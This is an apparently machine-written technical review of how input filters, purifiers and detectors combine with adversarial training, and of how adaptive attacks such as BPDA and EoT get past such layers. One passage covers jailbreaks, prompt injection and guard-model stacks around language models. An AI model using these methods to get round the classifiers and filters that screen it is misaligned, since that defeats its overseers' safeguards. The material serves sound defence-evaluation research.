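# Layering input defences with adversarial training, and how defence-in-depth is tested

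## The two kinds of defence and what it means to combine them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a typical one, a photograph of a king penguin with faint noise added, which an image classifier labels a chihuahua.

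The two broad kinds of defence are adversarial training and input-boundary defences. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks generated against it, so that its weights become harder to exploit. An input-boundary defence transforms, cleans or screens each input before it reaches the model, and leaves the weights unchanged. The two can be combined, but whether the combination works better depends on how the attacker works and which baseline it is compared with.

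### How much the attacker may change

Researchers normally limit how much the attacker can change an image, because an attacker who could repaint the whole picture would always win. This limit is called the budget and is written ε (epsilon). A digital colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. A popular way to set the limit, the L∞ norm, caps the largest change to any single number but lets the attacker change all of them, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) explain in *Feature Squeezing*. The usual budget is 8/255, which lets each number go up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 may end anywhere from 120 to 136. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes, are only 32 by 32 pixels, but the attacker still has 3,072 numbers to adjust in each one.

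The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss to find which way to change each pixel value to increase the loss most. The fast gradient sign method takes one full-size step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and clips the image back into the budget after each one.

### Adversarial training and its price

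Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, for an image x with correct label y, the attacker picks the perturbation δ, within the budget, that maximizes the loss L. In practice nobody solves this maximization problem exactly. The trainer picks the weights θ that minimize the worst-case loss, averaged over the data D. For each batch, the training loop runs a few PGD steps against the current weights, replaces the clean images with the attacked ones and updates the weights.

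Mądry and colleagues tested whether a few steps of PGD are enough by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and they kept arriving at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also be robust to other attacks that rely on gradients. This has held up fairly well. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under their strongest attack, and it scored 44.04% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard with a tougher standard test. An ordinary network scores 0% there.

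Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation as a normal one. Their best model used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to learn to sort small images into ten classes. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% with further scaling. Some of the remaining 10% probably doesn't reflect a flaw in the model, because people in a small study also got only about 90% of the attacked images right. The attack had changed some images so much that their original labels no longer fitted.

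Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry's network scored 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or the closest available architecture. With a budget of 8/255, the average gap in clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes, the gap was 8.5 points at half that budget. About half of the matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the other two barely change.

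### Defences at the input boundary

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, call input defences model-agnostic because they try to remove the perturbation from the image regardless of which classifier is used. The simplest ones apply the same fixed transformation to every image. For example, Guo and colleagues saved images as JPEGs at quality 75 or reduced their colour depth to 3 bits. The hope is that the perturbation lies in fine detail that the classifier doesn't need.

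An attacker can predict a fixed transformation, so Xie and colleagues randomised theirs. They resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then placed it at a random position inside a 331-pixel frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image, and the attacker cannot know which one the classifier will receive.

Purification is more ambitious because its goal is to restore the original image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step. DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image and then uses the model to remove the noise. It must add enough to hide the perturbation, but not so much that the object is lost too.

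A detector rejects suspicious inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Feature squeezing, a detector by Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier on the original image and on "squeezed" copies with fewer colours or some blur, and rejects the input if the predictions differ by more than a set threshold. It caught 85% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with around 5% false alarms, but the attacks used were not designed to evade the detector. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that strengthening existing attacks was enough to evade it.

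Engineers like these defences because they need no retraining of the classifier, and the same layer can go in front of almost any model and be replaced later without changing the weights. Nie and colleagues add that a purifier does not depend on the type of attack, whereas most adversarially trained models resist only the type they trained on. Xie's random resizing lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.7 points and added almost no computing time. Purifiers can be much slower. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) timed nine defences that do extra iterative work on every input, most of them purifiers, and the slowest took 518 times as long as the classifier alone.

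### One in front of the other

If p is the input layer and f is the model, the combined system, or stack, computes f(p(x)). An attack succeeds if f(p(x + δ)) is wrong for some δ within the budget. A detector fits the same notation if p can return "rejected" instead of an image, but evaluators must then decide how to score rejections, including those of clean images.

The attacker controls x + δ but has only indirect influence over the output of p. This helps the defender when p removes δ. But p can also hurt the defence, because adversarial training prepared f for images within ε of natural ones, and heavy compression or a generative model may produce images outside that range.

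Language models have the same two kinds of defence. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is hostile text inside something the model is processing, such as a web page or an email, that gets it to act against its instructions, for instance by leaking private data. These attacks have no natural ε, since the attacker can write anything. The counterpart of adversarial training is safety training on attacks, in which developers generate jailbreaks or injections against the model and adjust its weights until it refuses or ignores them.

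A guard model is a separate classifier at the system's boundary that screens text going in or coming out. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which one classifier scores the user's request, another scores the model's answer, and the user gets the answer only if both scores stay below their thresholds. Strictly, only the request classifier is an input-boundary defence, but the two are often used together. Lower thresholds stop more attacks but also cause more false refusals, which are harmless requests that the system blocks or declines. McKenzie and colleagues let their test pipelines refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they consider impractically high for most products.

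### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

An oblivious attack is built without regard to the defence, for instance against the base model alone (the same model without the added layers). An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Whether an attack is adaptive is separate from how much access the attacker has. A white-box attacker can see a system's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. An attacker can have every weight of the classifier and still be oblivious, as in many early tests of input defences. In one of Xie's tests, a strong iterative attack with full access to an ordinary classifier cut its accuracy to 0%. When the same images were randomly resized first, accuracy was 96.9%. Because the attack did not take the resizing into account, this score does not show that the defence is near-perfect. An adaptive attacker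 would want gradients through the whole stack. BPDA supplies usable gradients where a layer has no helpful ones, and EoT does so where a layer behaves randomly.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the system still classifies correctly under attack. Croce and colleagues stress that any real attack gives only an upper bound on it, because a better attack might have found perturbations that this one missed. A high score may therefore mean a strong defence or a weak attack. Work on language models more often reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attacked tasks in which the attacker gets the intended result. This rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets and what counts as a success. McKenzie and colleagues gave one of their attacks 40 tries per request and counted a success if any try worked, but they counted only answers that their grader rated maximally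 harmful.

RobustBench measures the robustness of image models on a common scale. It runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks, on every model, and lists a lower figure when someone finds a better attack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the top model is by Bartoldson and colleagues and classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack. An attacker can still make this model misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

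The entry just below the leader is a warning about add-ons. MeanSparse takes a robust model that has finished training and inserts an operator that damps small variations in its internal activations. It is not an input layer, but it raises the same question of whether an extra part helps a model that is already robust. RobustBench has figures for three such pairs:

| Robust model | Alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
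|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 (the leader) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case, the standard test shows a gain of one or two points, but an attack that accounts for the new operator turns it into a loss. Two of the losses are so small that "no benefit" may be a fairer description. The higher standard-test numbers are still cited. Bunzel's survey, for example, gives 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

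RobustBench cannot settle the question for input defences in general, because its rules exclude models with zero gradients, randomised models and models that run an optimisation on each input. These exclusions cover many of the defences above. Evidence about those defences has to come from evaluations designed for the specific combination being tested.

### Defence-in-depth and its premise

Defence-in-depth means layering several safeguards. AI developers borrowed the idea from older safety-critical fields. McKenzie and colleagues cite McGuiness (2001) for the term and equate it with the Swiss cheese model, which they credit to Reason (1990). In that model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI invoke the principle in their safety plans.

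The picture depends on the layers failing on different inputs. If the images that fool the classifier also slip past the filter, the filter adds nothing. An adaptive attacker does not have to find such images by chance, because they can search for them directly.

Xie and colleagues gave a reason to combine the two defences. Their model was adversarially trained on single-step attacks and failed against iterative ones, which random resizing was good at stopping, so they expected each defence to cover the other's weakness. In a 2017 competition, the combined defence scored 0.924 on a normalised scale, and the trained model alone scored 0.773. But the weakness that resizing covered was specific to single-step training. A model trained on PGD, like Mądry's, already has considerable resistance to iterative attacks, so it is much less clear what a random layer would add.

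### Three comparisons that people confuse

Suppose a team puts an input defence in front of an adversarially trained model, with no further training. The baseline is the model's accuracy on its own under the strongest known attack against it. The combined system has to exceed that accuracy under the strongest known attack against the combination. Only this comparison directly tests whether an input defence adds protection to adversarial training.

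If the layer is also present during training, the weights adapt to its output, and a gain may come from the changed training as much as from the filtering. Guo and colleagues found their transformations particularly effective when the network had trained on transformed images, though they used ordinary, not adversarial, training.

Many published stacks have no adversarially trained part. Examples include DiffPure in front of an ordinary classifier and a guard model around a language model that never trained on attacks. Undefended image classifiers have close to zero robust accuracy, so even a mediocre layer looks like progress. Croce and colleagues tested one purifier in front of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and measured 33.7% robust accuracy, up from 0%. A different purifier lowered the robust accuracy of an already robust classifier from 49.3% to 43.8%. The purifiers differed, so this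 is not a controlled comparison, but anyone who already has a robust model should not expect the first result to carry over.

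## How an attacker optimises against the whole stack

Projected gradient descent against a classifier f on its own repeats one update:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_i),\,y)\big)$$

Here x_i is the attacked image after i steps and y is its correct label. The sign function discards the size of each gradient component, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step α, and the projection Π clips the result back into the budget. For example, *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) uses 100 steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255.

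Suppose the attacker sends the finished image to a system with an input layer p. The attack tuned the perturbation to exact pixel values, which p changes. If p shifts the image by one pixel, for example, every adjustment ends up one pixel away from its target. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, noted that ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after small transformations like this. But when they searched for perturbations that survive, they found them easily. The classifier gave their altered ImageNet photographs the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of random rotations, rescalings, shifts and brightness changes. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

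So the failure of the first attack is very weak evidence of security. Many perturbations fool f, and some may also fool the stack, but an attack that never runs p cannot select for those.

### Putting the layer inside the loss

The attacker's remedy is to maximise the loss of f(p(x)) instead of f(x). The chain rule gives the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(f(p(x)),y) = J_p(x)^{\top} g, \qquad g = \nabla_z L(f(z),y)\big|_{z=p(x)}$$

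The vector g is the direction in which changes to the cleaned image raise the loss. J_p, the Jacobian of p, is a table of how strongly each output value of p responds to each input value. It converts g into a direction for x, the image the attacker controls. The rest of the update stays the same. The budget still applies to x, not to p(x), so p can turn a small change in x into a large change in p(x).

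If p is smooth, as a blur is, standard software computes this product automatically, and the attacker often needs nothing more. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies the cases where this does not work. J_p may be zero or meaningless, change at random between runs, or be a product of hundreds of matrices. In each case PGD can stall even though adversarial examples exist, which is called gradient masking. The paper uses "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by how the defence is built.

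### No useful gradient: BPDA

Suppose p rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 and the budget is 8. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so does everything from 92 to 108, so the attacker cannot change what the classifier receives for that pixel. A value of 110 also becomes 96, but 113 becomes 128, so a change of 3 at the input reaches the classifier as a change of 32. Rounding erases some perturbations and magnifies others, and the attacker wants to find the ones it magnifies. But the derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the gradient of the whole stack is zero and PGD never moves away from the starting image.

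Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real p when computing the prediction and replaces it with a smooth stand-in q when computing the gradient:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,(J_q(x_i)^{\top} g_i)\big), \qquad g_i = \nabla_z L(f(z),y)\big|_{z=p(x_i)}$$

The usual stand-in is the identity, q(x) = x, because a layer that cleans an image returns roughly the same image. J_q then drops out, and the attacker applies g_i directly to x_i. In the rounding example, if g_i is positive for the pixel at 110, the attack raises it to 111, 112 and then 113, and it crosses the threshold.

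Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The real p has to stay in the forward pass, because Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes worked far less well or not at all.

A single rounding step can make a defence look far more robust than it is. The third released version of SABRE, a preprocessor in front of an adversarially trained classifier, had a line of code that rounded the inputs of a denoising network to eight levels, and the system appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) switched that line off while computing the attack and back on for scoring, and accuracy fell to 0%. Eight levels were evidently fine enough for the attack to ignore the rounding.

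### Randomness: EoT

If p draws a random transformation t each time, a gradient through one draw describes a system that the attacker will probably not meet again. Expectation over Transformation (EoT), the method behind the turtle, averages the gradient over n fresh draws at every step:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\Big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_k(x_i)),\,y)\Big)$$

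Take an image with only two pixel values and a layer that applies transform A or transform B with equal probability. The gradient through A is (4, −1) and the gradient through B is (−1, 3). A suggests raising the first value and lowering the second, and B suggests the opposite. Their average is (1.5, 1), so EoT raises both. With a step size of 2, and treating the loss as linear over such a short distance, the results are:

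| Gradient used | Step | Change in loss under A | Change in loss under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (+2, −2) | +10 | −8 | +1 |
| B only | (−2, +2) | −10 | +8 | −1 |
| EoT | (+2, +2) | +6 | +4 | +5 |

EoT's direction is less effective against A or B than that draw's own direction, but it is the only one of the three that raises the loss under both. An attacker who used one draw per step and happened to get A and then B would be back at the original image after two steps, and someone who saw that attack fail might well conclude that the defence was strong.

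If the layer also rounds the image after transforming it, both gradients become (0, 0), and averaging more draws doesn't help. The attacker therefore uses both methods, running the transform and the rounding forwards, skipping the rounding in the backward pass, differentiating through the transform as before, and averaging the gradients. These gradients differ slightly from before because the attacker now evaluates g at the rounded images. If they are (3.5, −1.2) and (−0.9, 2.8), the average is (1.3, 0.8) and the step is still (+2, +2).

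Athalye and colleagues used this combination against two of Guo and colleagues' transformations, each of which is random and non-differentiable. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest of Guo's defences at the smallest budget Guo had considered.

Expectation over transformation (EoT) multiplies the computation an attack needs, since each random draw requires another run of the whole stack. Ten draws per step were enough to attack one randomised network in 2018. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) uses up to 128 on CIFAR-10, because an average over few draws is noisy.

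In principle, averaging can also fail because the gradients cancel, as they would have in the example if they had been (4, −1) and (−4, 1). Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that attacks on diffusion purifiers face a "gradient dilemma" of this general kind, and they attack only the more vulnerable random outcomes. Kassis and colleagues doubt that attacks need to be selective. They reran both attacks with corrected gradients, classifying each image by majority vote over ten purified copies. Against DiffPure, plain averaging left 39.45% of images correct and the selective attack left 38.28%, a difference of three images out of 256. Against a second purifier, GDMP, the selective attack was clearly weaker, leaving 25.39% correct compared with 16.8% for plain averaging. Their result is the better guide for these two purifiers, but it cannot rule out a defence whose gradients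 do cancel.

### Long computations

A diffusion purifier applies a denoising network again and again. Write p as K steps, p_1 to p_K, with x^(k) for the image after step k. The exact gradient then comes from working backwards one step at a time, starting from g_K = g:

$$g_{k-1} = J_{p_k}\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)^{\top} g_k$$

After the last of these, g_0 goes into the ordinary PGD update (averaged over draws if the purifier is random). The backward pass can need too much memory, because standard software stores every step's intermediate values until they are used. Du and colleagues ran out of graphics memory after 150 steps of a purifier that takes 1,500. Checkpointing solves this by saving only the image between steps and recomputing each step's intermediate values when the backward pass reaches that step. In their test, this took about twice as long and memory use stayed flat.

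Computing gradients through a diffusion purifier is easy to get wrong, however. Kassis and colleagues report faults in all the earlier implementations. In some, a rounding discrepancy probably made the denoiser run at slightly different time points in the backward pass than in the forward pass. A bug like this weakens the attack and so raises the defence's score, without causing a crash that would alert the evaluator.

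Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximate the gradient with less compute by removing the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and differentiating through this shortened purifier. The update is the BPDA rule with a q that matches the full purifier much more closely.

Even an exact gradient may shrink to nothing or blow up after so many multiplications. For this case Athalye and colleagues suggest searching only among images that the purifier leaves alone. If a smooth function h produces such images, so that p(h(u)) = h(u) for every u, then p drops out of the loss. The attacker takes steps on u while keeping h(u) within the budget:

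$$u_{i+1} = u_i + \alpha\,\nabla_u L(f(h(u_i)),\,y)$$

An attacker can also do without the layer's gradient. A transfer attack runs the first update in this section on the base model f alone, then checks which of the results fool f(p(x)). This is the oblivious attack, used deliberately and with more care. Croce and colleagues show how much that care matters by testing SODEF, a defence that adds a stabilising layer inside a robust classifier. The classifier alone had 53.9% robust accuracy, and SODEF appeared to raise this to 60.9% when tested on AutoAttack's output transferred from the classifier. But AutoAttack stops once the base model misclassifies an image, and it returns the clean image when it finds no adversarial example, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. A PGD variant that kept raising the base model's loss on every image reduced SODEF's robust accuracy to 52.2%.

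Attacks that need only the predicted label avoid gradients altogether. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with a perturbation so large that the system is already wrong, and then shrinks it. In outline, it proposes a candidate x′ closer to the original image and keeps it only if the stack still gets it wrong:

$$x_{i+1} = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } f(p(x')) \neq y \\ x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

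The attack succeeds if the perturbation ends up within the budget. Zero or misleading gradients don't affect it. RayS, another label-only attack, lowered the score of one of the test-time defences that Croce and colleagues examined from a reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as that of the underlying classifier.

### What happened to the defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried their methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attackers, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely, including Xie's random resizing, and the other one partly, all within the budgets that the defences' designers had set.

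The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. A variant that trains partly on attacks made against another model kept 15% at half that budget. Both figures are low, but the attackers could not push either below what the designers had claimed.

Three of the broken defences, including Guo's transformations and an early purifier called PixelDefend, had also been combined with adversarial training. With an ordinary classifier, PixelDefend's reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 46%, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9% using BPDA. They also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to a classifier trained by Mądry's method.

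The other combination used thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers trained the network on attacks against the encoded images and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA, using a smooth ramp to approximate the encoding, cut this to 30%, below the 47% achieved by adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding was present during training, so it alone cannot explain the loss. Athalye and colleagues blame the training attack, which was too weak to prepare the network for theirs.

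In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen newer defences they examined. Designers had already tested most of these defences with adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Several combinations with adversarial training were again weaker than adversarial training alone.

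The pattern continued with a 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which pools a network's internal representations at several noisy resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the randomness and pooling caused severe gradient masking. They used standard adaptive attacks to lower the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

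### Why the identity can be too weak a stand-in

BPDA with the identity worked so well in 2018 that many later designers treated it as the strongest test available for a purifier. But it assumes that the purifier responds to small input changes as the identity would, which can be badly wrong even when the purifier's output looks almost the same as its input. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) points out that the method ignores the effect of purification on the gradient.

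A layer that replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average shows the problem. Suppose g, the loss gradient at the layer's output, is (3, −1). If the attacker uses the identity in place of the layer's derivative, they raise the first pixel by 2 and lower the second by 2. The average stays the same, so the classifier's input doesn't change, and the same thing happens at every later step. The true gradient with respect to the original pixels is (1, 1). Raising both pixels by 2 raises the average by 2 and the loss by 4. Testing only with the identity attack would therefore make the layer look perfectly robust, even though an attack using the true gradient gets through at once.

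Measurements on real purifiers show the same effect. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Purifier | Tested by | Identity BPDA | Gradient through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| GDMP | Lee and Kim | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Energy-based model, 1,500 steps | Du and colleagues | 49.80% | 6.08% |

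For the last column, Lee and Kim used their shortened purifier wherever the exact gradient would not fit in memory, so even those figures may be too high. PixelDefend's 9% is also only an upper bound, because it comes from BPDA.

SABRE's first release had a differentiable preprocessor, but the evaluation code wrapped it in an identity BPDA step anyway, which discarded the useful gradient. Carlini removed the wrapper, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. In the second release he had to add a wrapper, because a faulty "differentiable rounding" function had gradients that pointed away from the adversarial examples. BPDA's strength as an attack depends on the preprocessor p, so an evaluator has to check what p does before deciding whether to use it.

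Using the full gradient does not always make an attack stronger. Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure under a strict rule that counts an image as lost if any of ten purified copies fools the classifier. Under this rule, 32.81% of images survived identity BPDA, 36.91% survived an earlier team's full-gradient attack, and 17.19% survived their own. The earlier full-gradient attack therefore did worse than BPDA's crude approximation, though it also used a different optimiser, which may account for part of the gap. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a front end that masks gradients to a remarkable degree even though it is fully differentiable and contains nothing like JPEG compression.

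Careful evaluators now use BPDA only for the parts of a defence that need it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web-shop pages shown to AI agents, differentiates exactly through every denoising step, averages over noise draws and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. Even this attack was not at full strength, since extending it to 180 steps with one extra restart, on 20 pages, lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points (uncertainty range 2.5 to 30).

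## Filters and purifiers in front of an adversarially trained classifier

An attacker can optimise through almost any input layer, so a layer in front of a robust classifier is useful only if it still helps under such an attack. When researchers have added a layer to a fixed robust classifier and attacked the whole system, the layer's gains have mostly disappeared, and some layers have made the classifier much weaker. Many designers have assumed that the layer would still help. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies purifiers based on image compression, expresses the usual view that purifiers "should work independently" of any robustness the classifier has from adversarial training, in which case the two gains would roughly add up.

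### How a layer can take robustness away

Suppose the classifier f gives the correct label y for every image within a distance ε of p(x), the processed version of a clean image x. Suppose also that p stretches distances by at most a factor L:

$$\|p(x+\delta)-p(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

If the attacker's perturbation δ is no larger than ε/L, then p(x + δ) lies within ε of p(x), and f still outputs y. The stack therefore has a guaranteed radius of ε/L. For example, if f withstands changes of up to 8/255 and L = 2, the stack is guaranteed to withstand only changes of up to 4/255.

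For a linear filter under the L∞ norm, L is the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights. A blur that replaces each pixel with half of itself plus a quarter of each of its two neighbours has L = 1. It cannot enlarge a perturbation, but it doesn't shrink the worst one, because raising every pixel by 8 raises every blurred pixel by 8. A sharpening filter with weights −0.5, 2 and −0.5 has L = 3. If the attacker raises a pixel by 8 and lowers both neighbours by 8, the filtered value of that pixel rises by 24.

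A layer with L below 1 shrinks perturbations, but it does not necessarily add protection. For example, halving the contrast of every image halves every perturbation, which would double the guaranteed radius if the classifier were as robust around the processed images as around the originals. But it also halves the distance between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, so the classifier has only half as much room around each processed image, and the two effects cancel. The guarantee requires f to be robust around p(x), whereas adversarial training used perturbed versions of natural images. A layer can therefore do harm by enlarging perturbations or by moving clean images to places where the classifier is less robust.

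A large L removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the layer may stretch images only in directions that don't affect the classifier's answer. An adaptive attacker searches for stretched directions that change the answer.

One-bit rounding can do both kinds of harm. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it turns everything below 0.5 into 0 and everything else into 1. If the attacker moves a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51, the classifier receives a change from 0 to 1, which is 50 times as large. This factor grows without limit as the change across the threshold shrinks, so no finite L exists. A classifier trained to withstand changes within the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, then receives a change about 32 times that size.

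The same layer protects a pixel at 0.3, because the attacker can't push it over the threshold. If an image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 6% of them are close enough to the threshold for the attacker to push across. In a CIFAR-10 image, that is roughly 190 of the 3,072 numbers. The attacker can flip each of these between 0 and 1, for a total change of about 190. Without the layer, the attacker could change all 3,072 numbers by 0.031 each, for a total of about 96. One-bit rounding suits scanned handwriting much better, because nearly every pixel there is already close to black or white.

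Rounding also changes clean images substantially. It shifts a mid-grey value by up to 0.5, sixteen times the attacker's budget, and reduces a photograph to at most eight pure colours, leaving it far from anything the classifier trained on.

### Compression and thermometer codes

Early designers of simple filters expected them to complement adversarial training. Xu and colleagues argued that feature squeezing combines easily with adversarial training because squeezing changes the input while training changes the model. The two are indeed easy to combine, but that doesn't show that their protection is cumulative.

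JPEG compression is just as easy to add. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a JPEG filter lowered clean accuracy on web-shop pages by 3.0 points. Accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the filter, but fell to 8.3% when the attacker accounted for it, with an uncertainty range of 1.7 to 16.7 because the test used only 60 pages. These figures are for JPEG alone, without adversarial training, but they suggest that it would give a robust model little reliable protection.

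Thermometer encoding is an early defence that researchers did test in combination with adversarial training. With ten levels, it gives pixel values of 0.72 and 0.75 the same code, so a small change may have no effect. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, repeats the inventors' claim that the encoding and adversarial training together beat adversarial training alone. The rounding example suggests why that claim was doubtful. With a budget of 0.031, an attacker can push more than half of all evenly spread pixel values across one of the nine boundaries between levels, and each crossing flips a whole entry of the code.

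Under the attack by Athalye and colleagues, a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training was much less accurate than one with adversarial training alone. With the encoding and ordinary training, accuracy fell to 0%, so any robustness the combination had probably came from the adversarial training. But the network was trained with the encoding in place, so the experiment did not test adding a layer to a robust model that had already been trained.

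### Denoisers that weaken a robust classifier

A direct test has to keep the classifier fixed. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* with three neural networks that clean up images. APE-G comes from a generative adversarial network, HGD is a denoiser guided by the classifier's internal features, and NRP learns to purify images without labels. All three came from published defences that had done well against oblivious attacks.

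The classifiers were small CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained in different ways, including Mądry's method and two later variants, MMA and MART. Zhou and colleagues ran a 40-step PGD attack through denoiser and classifier together, with a budget of 8/255, and measured these accuracies:

| Layer in front | Mądry's method | MMA | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.29% | 43.56% | 48.54% |
| APE-G | 27.35% | 29.02% | 34.34% |
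| NRP | 13.71% | 16.56% | 21.32% |
| HGD | 7.86% | 9.09% | 10.97% |

Every denoiser made every classifier less robust, and HGD removed more than three quarters of the robustness. Zhou and colleagues call this the "robustness degradation effect". Clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in every case, so testing only on ordinary images would have missed the effect.

The distances suggest that enlargement was a large part of the problem. Before denoising, the attacked images were on average 7.51 from the clean originals in L1 distance, which adds up the changes to all the pixel values. The denoiser increased this distance to 18.68, about two and a half times as far. This ratio isn't exactly L, because both distances are measured from the unprocessed originals, so the second also includes any change the denoiser makes to a clean image.

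Zhou and colleagues blame the way such denoisers are trained. The designers generate attacks against the classifier alone and train the denoiser to undo them. Because the classifier never changes, the attacks don't adapt as the denoiser learns. The denoiser therefore learns to correct only a narrow set of perturbations, and nothing in its training limits how much it amplifies others. The adaptive attacker then looks for an input that the denoiser handles badly.

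Retraining APE-G and HGD on attacks against the full system restored much, but not all, of the lost robustness. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a new denoiser, JATP. At each training step, they attack the combined system by disrupting its internal features, then update only the denoiser's weights. The loss is lower when the final label is correct and when the features and pixels stay close to those of the clean image.

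JATP scored 41.65%, 41.73% and 46.75% on the three classifiers, far better than the older denoisers but still 1.6 to 1.8 points below having no layer. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second version jointly with a classifier, then moved it in front of the same three fixed models. It did slightly better, at 43.89%, 42.82% and 48.29%, but beat the bare classifier only on the first model, by 0.6 points.

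So the remedy mostly fixes damage the denoiser caused. A layer that returned every image unchanged would match the bare classifier without any training. JATP did raise clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, which may matter to a user who cares more about ordinary images than about attacks.

### Nine defences that optimise at test time

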